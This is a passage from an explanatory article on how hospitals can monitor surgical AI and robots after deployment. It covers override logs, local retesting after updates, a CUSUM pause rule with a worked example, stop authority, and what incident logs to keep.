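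The American College of Radiology recommends logging every acceptance, rejection and override in a standard form. If the override rate falls, the software may have improved or the surgeons may have stopped checking. Reviewing a random sample of accepted targets helps to distinguish these explanations. The log should also include near misses, and the hospital should settle the form before the first patient. In the British spine programme, the number of cases with data varied from 39 to 49 because the team introduced checklist items gradually.

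The hospital also needs to separate results by scanner, age group and diagnosis, although the groups soon become small. If 12 of the 60 patients came from a second scanner and none had a failure, the true failure rate for that scanner could still be 22%.

Every update needs a local test, even one that the manufacturer may release under a change control plan. *Portable endovascular disposable robotic assistant (PEDRA) for image-guided peripheral endovascular interventions* describes a robot for procedures inside blood vessels. In five of the first ten cases, an oversensitive safety feature put the robot into error mode and the doctors had to continue by hand. After an update, this happened in none of the next ten, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The combined figure of five in 20 describes neither version, so if an update changes how a system finds the target or moves, the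 hospital should restart its count of clean cases from zero.

### A running chart that triggers a pause

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations, so it can detect a change that no single case would reveal. The learning-curve studies used these charts to track operating time. There does not seem to be a published threshold for pausing surgical AI, so all the numbers in this example are invented.

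A hospital's leads normally end up 1.4 mm from the plan on average, and the team wants to notice if the average rises to 2.0 mm. It sets an allowance halfway between the two, at 1.7 mm, and updates a running total after each lead:

new total = old total + error − 1.7 mm, or zero if the result is negative

The team pauses when the total reaches 2.0 mm. The hospital installs an update after the third lead.

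| Lead | Error | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 mm | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 mm | 0.2 mm |
| 3 | 1.1 mm | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 mm | 0.4 mm |
| 5 | 1.8 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 6 | 2.3 mm | 1.1 mm |
| 7 | 1.6 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 8 | 2.4 mm | 1.7 mm |
| 9 | 2.2 mm | 2.2 mm: pause |

No lead was more than 2.4 mm off, so a rule that investigated only errors above 3 mm would have missed the change.

The threshold is a compromise between fast detection and few false pauses. If individual errors vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 mm, a threshold of 2.0 mm detects the rise after about seven leads on average but causes a false pause about once in 75 leads. Raising the threshold to 4.0 mm reduces false pauses to about one in 1,000 leads, but detection takes about 13 leads. The lower threshold is probably better here because patients can still have surgery with the old method during a pause.

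Some events should stop the system at once, such as a target on the wrong side, the use of another patient's scan or a robot movement that nobody can explain. Anyone in the operating room should be able to stop using the system for that patient. The hospital should also decide beforehand who may take it offline for everyone, as the American College of Radiology recommends, and who may restart it. The legal duty to report harm still applies while the system is paused.

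### What to log

To reconstruct an incident, an investigator needs the records described in the TruDi case and several others. The hospital should keep:

- the original scans, a record of which series the software used, and every transformation between them
- the software's output before anyone edited it, and the final plan, with the name and time of each change
- the version of every linked program, the settings, and the serial numbers of the instruments
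- the registration, the landmark checks and any restart
- the positions and alerts on the screen and, for a robot, its commands, measured movements and stops
- the surgeon's reason for accepting or overriding the output in any disputed step
- the scan after surgery and the patient's later results

For an adaptive stimulator, the log should also include each change to the thresholds and limits, the stored brain signal, and the times when the patient paused adaptation.

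All the devices need synchronised clocks. If the navigation computer's clock is 40 seconds ahead of the robot's, an alert it gives 20 seconds before the robot moves will appear in the logs 20 seconds after the movement. Staff should also copy the logs to the hospital's own storage before an engineer repairs or updates the system, since reinstalling the software may erase them. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short, because a lead can cause problems, and a patient can sue, years after the operation.
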